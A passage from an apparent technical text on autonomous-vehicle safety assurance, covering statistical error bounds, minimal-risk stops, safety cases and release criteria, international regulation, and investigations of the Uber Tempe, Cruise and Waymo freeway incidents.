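If the next run comes from the same conditions as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it is among the smallest 990 is 99 per cent. This holds for any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

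The 99 per cent is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. For one particular set, the true error rate will typically be between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. The 99 per cent is also an average over pedestrians. If children make up 2 per cent of the runs, the bound could fail in 30 per cent of the runs with children and still meet the target overall. The method also still needs a lot of data for rare events, since a target of one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs.

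More seriously, the guarantee fails when conditions change, because the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose 6 per cent of the summer errors were larger than 0.4 metres. If darkness and umbrellas doubled every error in November, 6 per cent would exceed the 0.8-metre bound, six times the target. Retraining the predictor also invalidates the old ranking. Using the bound can invalidate it too, because pedestrians may behave differently when a shuttle leaves them more room.

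The shuttle can check for such changes by measuring where the pedestrian is two seconds after each prediction. In 500 runs, the bound should fail about five times, so 20 failures would be a clear warning. But this check works only for people the detector can still see, and it needs many runs to reveal a problem.

### Where the vehicle stops

When a monitor raises an alarm or a part fails, a driverless vehicle usually carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal-risk condition. The British standards body's *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2020) initially defined this as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, a revised version called it a stable, stopped condition that the vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. The simplest manoeuvres in the ISO (2024) standard are stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. More capable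 vehicles can pull onto the shoulder or drive to a parking space.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, from power failures and flash ice to passengers' behaviour. They stress that the resulting position carries the least risk available at the time but may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the vehicle's surroundings does not count as a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

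If the shuttle's camera fails on a tram crossing, for example, stopping at once may be the worst choice. With a working lidar, it could creep to a lay-by 40 metres away in about half a minute at 5 km/h, slow enough to stop in less than a metre. The proof for the safety controller would not reveal this problem if it covered only collisions while the shuttle was moving.

Remote support can fall behind when many vehicles need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections with dark traffic lights, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo programs its cars to treat such intersections as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that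 day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

The power cut was a common cause of failure. A remote team that can easily help one stranded car may be unable to help hundreds, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Stopped vehicles can also delay rescuers. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists several such incidents from public records, including one in which a driverless car reportedly obstructed an ambulance after a shooting in Austin. These incidents show that a developer has to count the harm from stopping as part of the residual risk, although the list does not show how often such incidents happen.

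Rules for leaving the stopped position are less developed. According to Kröger and Brettin, European Union rules require the vehicle's self-checks, a human operator or both to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone, while the ISO standard always requires human involvement. Neither gives detailed instructions for a partly working vehicle, such as one that has lost its backup power supply. The operator may have to decide with incomplete data after hours in which nothing happened.

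Regulators may not hear about badly chosen stops either. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International commented in April 2026 that the UN's draft rules for driverless systems required reports when a vehicle failed to reach a minimal-risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place.

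## Safety cases and the decision to release

Before the town lets the shuttle carry passengers, someone has to decide whether its FMEA tables, simulated crossings, proofs and monitors give enough assurance that it is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that others can check it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear and defensible argument that supports a claim about a system's safety in a particular context. Standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one.

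### A short safety case for the shuttle

The top claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers through the town centre at up to 20 km/h, in dry weather and rain but not on ice. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. Counter-evidence, which engineers also call a defeater, is any reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it.

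| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports pedestrians early enough to stop | Recorded approaches to pedestrians | The recordings resemble the town | Late reports in low sun |
| The planner orders braking in time for everyone reported | Mathematical proof | Detector and planner take at most half a second | Longer delays on the shuttle's own computer |
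| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² on dry streets and 2 m/s² in rain | Track tests, daily brake checks | Staff carry out the checks | Worn pads, oil on the road |
| After a fault, the shuttle stops where it endangers nobody | Simulated and staged faults | The remote operator can be reached | A power cut that also disables the mobile network |

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols in which claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". The diagram helps readers see which claims depend on which. In the table, for example, the planner's proof is of no use for a pedestrian the detector never reports.

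### From test results to a claim about the vehicle

The claim about the detector is the hardest to support, because the developers have test results for a network and need a conclusion about a vehicle. They can work out what the detector must do from the shuttle's stopping distance. The shuttle needs 8.6 metres on a dry street and 12.5 metres in rain to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian from 20 km/h, including the half-second delay. If the detector's range is 15 metres, it has only 2.5 metres in rain, or about four images, in which to report someone. The detector must therefore report every pedestrian in the path before the shuttle comes within 12.5 metres. Testers need recordings of whole approaches to check this, since a score for single images does not show when the detector reported the pedestrian.

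If the developers record 3,000 approaches and the detector is never late, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, by the same arithmetic as for miles without a failure. But if ten shuttles each meet 100 pedestrians in their path a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about one late detection a day. Many of these would not end in a collision, because people step aside, but the developers would need evidence for that too.

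The developers could add the simple lidar program that stops the shuttle for any solid object. If it misses 1 in 1,000 of the people whom the detector reports late, both will fail in the same encounter about once in a million encounters, or once in three years. But the detector did not report anyone late in the 3,000 recordings, so the developers cannot use them to measure how well the lidar program finds such people. They would have to stage thousands of difficult approaches, with dark coats and low sun. Alternatively, they could halve the shuttle's speed, which would give the detector about 35 images in rain instead of four.

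### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this step called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which run alongside the development of the component:

1. Define the component's role, the vehicle around it and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as the 12.5-metre rule.
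3. Specify what the training and test data must contain, and check that they do.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Test the finished model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install it in the vehicle and check that the vehicle meets its own requirements.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. Paterson and colleagues use a road-sign detector to show why the first stage matters. A detector could score well on recognising signs but put one in the wrong place, making a car stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

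*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believes was the first comprehensive application of AMLAS by people other than its authors. Their system is similar to the shuttle in that it brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The safety case contained 34 items of evidence, even though the operational design domain was deliberately minimal. The team tested the detector inside a running vehicle as well as on stored images, because tests of the model alone miss many safety violations.

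Borg and colleagues also learned that simulated pictures are particularly weak examples of scenes without a pedestrian, presumably because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody modelled. They also found that the whole team had to agree on the formula for choosing among trained models, because it settled trade-offs such as how many false alarms to accept for one fewer missed pedestrian. They conclude that their evidence is sufficient for the component, but this conclusion applies only to the simulator, not to real streets.

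AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues say that they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models. AMLAS also covers only the component, not the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, a companion method from York with eight stages for assessing the whole system in its surroundings. The AMLAS case forms part of the resulting safety case.

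### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety case of a complete autonomous vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which runs to 291 pages and covers driverless trucks as well as cars. The standard contains long lists of prompts, which are topics that a developer has to consider when writing the argument, such as foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. Cybersecurity is mostly outside its scope, apart from a required security plan.

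The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add their own prompts. The shuttle's developers could therefore meet every requirement and still overlook something specific to their town, such as its trams.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

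The most detailed public account of a release decision comes from Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo. The company applies twelve criteria before it releases a new version of its driving system, and it builds its safety case around them:

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether hazard analyses are complete and the resulting safety requirements verified |
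| Cybersecurity | How feasible each known attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
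| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
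| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" within set times |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new dangers in service, with the option of suspending it |

One reference driver for collision avoidance is a model of a person who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, a stricter standard than the average motorist. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run the candidate software through every scenario chosen for the intended area, record collisions and serious injuries, and compare the totals with the acceptance criteria. They also report how the intended area differs from earlier ones.

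The specialist in charge of each method writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Besides approving or refusing the release, the board can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, introduce the version gradually, or limit how many miles the fleet drives in each city. If the evidence cannot rule out a rate of one serious crash per 2 million miles, for example, a limit of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of such crashes to at most 0.1 while the company collects more data.

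Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore check whether Waymo considers the right topics, but not how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues also explain that nobody can yet add the different risks into a single figure, so the board combines the twelve results by judgement. Two boards could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same reports.

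In November 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD completed an audit of Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard on assurance. The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. It is useful evidence that the company follows its own process, but it did not independently assess whether the cars are safe.

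### Three meanings of "safe enough"

The top claim of a safety case contains a word such as "acceptably", which developers and regulators define in three main ways. The first requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The second, called positive risk balance, requires it to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The third requires it to be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the residual risk stays below an agreed level.

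The third test is incomplete until someone sets that level, often by using one of the other two. *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats positive risk balance as one possible criterion for it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that under earlier United Nations and European Union rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The first and third tests are almost the same under those rules.

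The first two tests can easily give different results. Suppose that over a certain distance on the shuttle's route, human drivers would injure ten people, careful human drivers four, and the shuttle six. The shuttle has a positive risk balance but fails the test of the careful driver. If a town rejected it, four more people would be injured over that distance, unless the town found a way to make its human drivers more careful.

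The two tests give different results for Waymo's cars. By the company's count, the cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they pass the test of positive risk balance for injuries. However, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that they have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A careful driver stops for school buses, so in this situation the cars fail the careful-driver test.

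Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on the definition. If the definition only counts injuries, the fault might have no noticeable effect on the total. If it examines each known hazard, the fault is hard to defend, because a child could run out from behind the bus and a developer can correct the behaviour. Favarò and colleagues want developers to assess both totals and single events. Waymo's criteria do this by listing traffic rules separately from predicted collisions. That seems the better approach, since a low total does not justify leaving a known and correctable danger in place. However, the school bus failures happened even though Waymo had a criterion for traffic rules.

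### What the United Nations rules require

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 combine the careful-driver test with the unreasonable-risk test (Shoosmiths, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*). They apply from Level 3 upwards, so they exclude driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Manufacturers must submit a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service, run an audited safety management system and fit a recorder for safety data. According to Sidley, the January draft also required them to describe the operational design domain, including roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. The draft's performance requirements were qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid.

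The forum deliberately relied less on fixed tests, the co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Even the meaning of "careful driver" remains open. A proposed amendment in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, without presuming that any one approach is better. One company could compare its system with a model of an attentive driver and another could use accident statistics, and they might reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

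The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a national authority approves a vehicle before sale, and the other countries that apply the rules accept that approval without further checks. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement but voted for the rules under a 1998 one, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. Each country then decides how to put the rules into its own law.

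Under mutual recognition, other countries depend on the competence of the authority that first approves a vehicle. Switzerland asked whether the draft's expertise requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval, and Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. A country could therefore have to admit a vehicle even if none of its own officials has the expertise to assess the safety case.

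The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 countries (at least 13) object. At a workshop on 15 October, officials and manufacturers began discussing how to apply it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

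### The United States and China

The US vote does not change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot adopt the rules only has to notify the forum and explain why. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy them into its regulations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case does not meet that requirement.

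NHTSA is planning different rules. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, and tests to measure them, before the current presidential term ends. It had not yet asked for public comments. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

Fixed tests would give that certainty and would suit some known problems, since an inspector can easily stage a stopped school bus. But they cover only what their designers thought of, and Navya's Las Vegas shuttle would have passed a test of stopping 3 metres from an obstacle. A safety case can cover more but relies on the assessor's judgement. Regulators could use both, with fixed tests for behaviour every vehicle needs and a safety case for everything else.

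China announced its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires a system to be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). A Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether its driver can take over, and must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. In January a Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

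| | What the manufacturer must show | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 agreement | Safety of a competent and careful driver, no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority, before sale | End of January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| UN, 1998 agreement | The same | Depends on each country's law | When a country adopts it |
| United States (planned) | Passing tests of specified driving behaviour | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No date yet |
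| China | Safety of a qualified and attentive driver | Government regulators, who approved the first Level 3 cars in 2025 | 1 July 2027 |

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation has begun with systems that leave a person in charge. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that contains the agency's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning. The guidance covers Level 1 applications, in which the software assists a person. These levels differ from those for cars. Level 1 would include a detector that warns pilots of a No Entry sign, but not software that steers the aircraft by itself.

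An industry report covered in the same survey makes recommendations on robustness, interpretability and run-time assurance for learned components. Run-time assurance, which matches the ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft, lets much of the safety argument rest on the monitor and the backup instead of the network. It works only where a safe backup exists, and there may not be one for a shuttle on a tram crossing.

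### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that sets out to argue that its vehicle is safe may collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Suppose the shuttle's detector is late in two of the 3,000 approaches, and the developers discard both because of a timing fault in the recordings. They may be right to do so, but unless they also check the 2,998 successes for the same fault, they are applying a stricter standard to unfavourable results. Discarding the two late detections lowers the 95 per cent limit on the detector's failure rate from about 1 in 480 to 1 in 1,000.

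The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in this way, but one case cannot show how often this happens. The problem may not be specific to safety cases, since people who already believed the aircraft was safe might have hurried through a checklist too.

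Favarò and colleagues explain that the safety experts who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who develop and carry out the safety methods. The methods' owners check that the case describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole releases.

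All these people work for the same company, however, and share its interest in releasing the vehicle. Outside reviewers do not, but they need access to the evidence, not only to the procedures that TÜV SÜD audited. The UN rules could provide that access, because the January draft allowed authorities to demand demonstrations or further tests. Borg and colleagues published their entire system and safety case so that anyone can look for errors, but a company with trade secrets is unlikely to publish as much.

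Teams can also make counter-evidence a required part of the argument, as in the shuttle's table, and assign someone to find it. Researchers have tried using language models to suggest defeaters. This may produce objections the team missed, but the team still decides which ones to take seriously. The crash record after release is harder to explain away, but a small fleet like the town's would build one too slowly to correct a biased argument, so an independent assessor matters more there than at Waymo.

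### Vehicles that follow spoken or written instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. The shuttle's detector and planner each have their own claims and evidence, but separating these is harder for a model that combines perception, reasoning and action. Instructions from passengers also create a new kind of hazard. For example, a passenger might tell the vehicle to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

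*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable templates for this part of the safety case. One supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but be useless. Whether an instruction is safe can also depend on where it is given. "Stop here" is reasonable beside a lay-by but dangerous on a tram crossing.

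Standard hazard analysis identifies only what could go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it to also list the expected results of safe instructions. They used nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, to divide each claim into parts that evidence could support. They then built a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives using camera images in the CARLA simulator.

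Yu and colleagues show how to organise such an argument, but they do not measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction or refuses a safe one. They leave ambiguous and deliberately deceptive instructions for later work. The safety case may be hardest to support for these instructions, because a developer can list nine driving situations but not everything a passenger might say.

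## Investigating failures after release

A safety case depends on assumptions about streets, people and staff, and a crash can show that one of them was wrong. Investigators first establish the sequence of events, mostly from the vehicle's recordings. They then ask why the vehicle behaved as it did, why the people supervising it did not prevent the harm, and why the organisation had put the vehicle and its supervisors in that situation.

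### Root causes and CAST

The simplest kind of investigation works back along the chain of events until the investigator chooses to stop at one, which is called the root cause. After the Las Vegas shuttle collision, an investigator could have stopped at the truck driver, the 3-metre rule or the hand-held controller in its closed compartment, and each choice would have led to a different remedy. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, calls stopping at one cause "root cause seduction" and warns that organisations that do it tend to have the same accident again.

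CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP, is Leveson's alternative. It examines a past accident using the same model of controllers, commands and feedback that STPA uses to examine a design. As *Engineering a Safer World* describes it, analysts identify the hazard and the safety constraint that should have prevented it, draw the control structure, and list the events that led to the accident. They examine the physical system first, then work up the control structure level by level. For each person or organisation, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its decisions made sense at the time. They also look for poor communication between levels and for safeguards that had weakened over the years.

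The lecture notes apply this to a Comair airliner that crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after trying to take off from a runway that was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots believed they were on the longer runway and had not checked that their compass heading matched it. A traditional investigation could stop there and recommend more training.

At the next level up, the analysis found that building work had changed the route to the runway, and the pilots' chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline did not include it in the pilots' papers. A single tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar, and cleared the aircraft for take-off without confirming where it was. Managers had asked for two controllers, but only verbally. Retraining the pilots would not have fixed any of these problems.

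CAST does not measure how much each factor contributed, so it gives little help in deciding what to fix first. The lecture notes also say that investigators can almost always find operator error, flawed management decisions and a poor safety culture. If so, finding them at a company that has had a crash does not show that it is worse than its competitors. CAST also needs facts that many accident reports leave out.

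### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
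|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

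Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It takes at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so the software repeatedly treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

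The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that delay, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would have done little by itself. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² per second. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would still have been about 23 mph. Preventing the crash required the software to predict the woman's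 path several seconds earlier.

The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone. The driver looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid it.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. A CAST analysis of the same facts would not put one person's failure above the rest, and would examine why so much depended on that person. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. Cameras filmed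 the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

An STPA could have found the problem, since "the planner does not brake for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk" is an obvious entry in its table of unsafe control actions. Simulating a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road could also have found it. The report contains no evidence that Uber had systematically traced this hazard, but the company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and drivers said they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a known unsafe scenario, and Uber relied on the safety driver to handle it.

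### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and injuring her severely.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two firms' timelines and found several points where a better design would have helped. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that other road users might collide with each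 other. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car would have avoided her completely if it had braked at that moment, but it sent its braking command half a second later.

After the impact, the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. It wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and began a minimal-risk manoeuvre to get out of traffic. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving, so they could not prevent the manoeuvre. The car stopped because the woman's body made a wheel spin and the software detected a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have driven as far as 30 metres.

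Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true but argues that a robotaxi will regularly face emergencies that others cause and must respond reasonably. This is a sound objection to ending an investigation at the first cause, particularly since the Nissan's driver had no part in the robotaxi's decision to pull over.

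STPA deals with this kind of error directly, because pulling over is usually a safe command but becomes harmful in one situation. A team that asked when the manoeuvre would be dangerous might well have thought of a person under the car. It could then have required the car to wait for remote staff after any contact with a pedestrian, and tested this with a dummy. The public record does not establish whether Cruise had done such an analysis, because both commissioned reviews excluded safety engineering. Koopman reports that staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman through the collision. That suggests they considered such events too unlikely to design for, though they said it after the crash, when they had reason to defend the design.

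The organisational failure continued after the crash. Remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team did not work it out until early the next morning. In meetings with officials, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging. According to the Quinn Emanuel findings quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems made the video hard or impossible for regulators to see, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this reason.

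Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the second movement, as Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise paid $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

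Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence so far did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. The later admission deserves more weight, especially because, as Stanford CIS pointed out, the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Omitting the second movement also mattered for safety. It made the crash look like one that a careful driver might not have avoided, and it gave regulators no reason to ask about a manoeuvre that every other Cruise car could still carry out.

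### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

Waymo's problem with roadworks was known by July 2026, when Claims Journal reported that the company had recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. Waymo later returned to the freeways, and on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

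On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for carrying passengers and for testing, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Fortune, Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. Later that month Carscoops reported two Waymo recalls, one of which still had no fix (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

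No official investigation has yet published the causes, so we don't know whether the November failures had the same origin as the earlier ones. The cars may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it and planned a path through it. An investigator using CAST would also ask whether the road authority had told Waymo about the closure, what remote staff could see, and what evidence managers had relied on when they decided to resume freeway driving.

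Simulation and track tests with varied cones, barriers and patrol cars could have revealed such behaviour. Waymo very probably ran such tests, since its release criteria include traffic rules and monitoring in service, but it has published no results for construction closures. The company's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything is not counted as a crash.

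### What large collections of failures show

Companies can also look for patterns across many failures. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, usually from behind. The Uber car hit a bent bollard in one incident and a parked car in another, after the safety driver had taken over. In the other two, passing pedestrians vandalised stationary cars. Ranking these incidents by frequency would have led the company to work on rear-end collisions. None involved a car hitting a pedestrian, so the ranking would not have alerted the company to the risk of its most serious failure, the Tempe crash.

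Software faults are easier to collect, because programmers record each repair. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 changes to the code of Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and identified 499 bugs. They sorted these into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of affected component. The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configuration, so ordinary software testing remains important even though neural networks attract most of the attention.

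The study covers only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, and a count of bugs does not show how often each would endanger anyone. It also provides little information about functional insufficiencies. In Tempe, the car reported no sensor or system failure, and it discarded an object's earlier positions by design, so a programmer comparing the code with its specification would have found nothing to correct.

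Investigations of other companies' crashes can fill some of these gaps. In 2017 the NTSB linked a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, to a driver who relied too much on a partly automated car. It recommended that six manufacturers improve how their cars detect inattentive drivers. Decades of research had also found that people become worse at noticing failures as the failures become rarer. These findings were available to Uber before it reduced its crews to one person.

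### From a finding to a regression test

A regression test checks that a fault has not returned, and developers run it on every new version of the software. To make one from a crash, they rebuild the scene in a simulator from the vehicle's recordings. They first run the old software, which should fail as it did on the road. If it does not, the reconstruction is missing something that mattered. Once the old software fails the same way, they run the new version.

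Uber replayed the crash in simulation for the NTSB, using software from September 2018. The simulated car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is evidence that the software changes addressed the known failure. But the programmers knew which case they had to pass, and one successful replay does not show how the car would respond to someone in a wheelchair or someone running.

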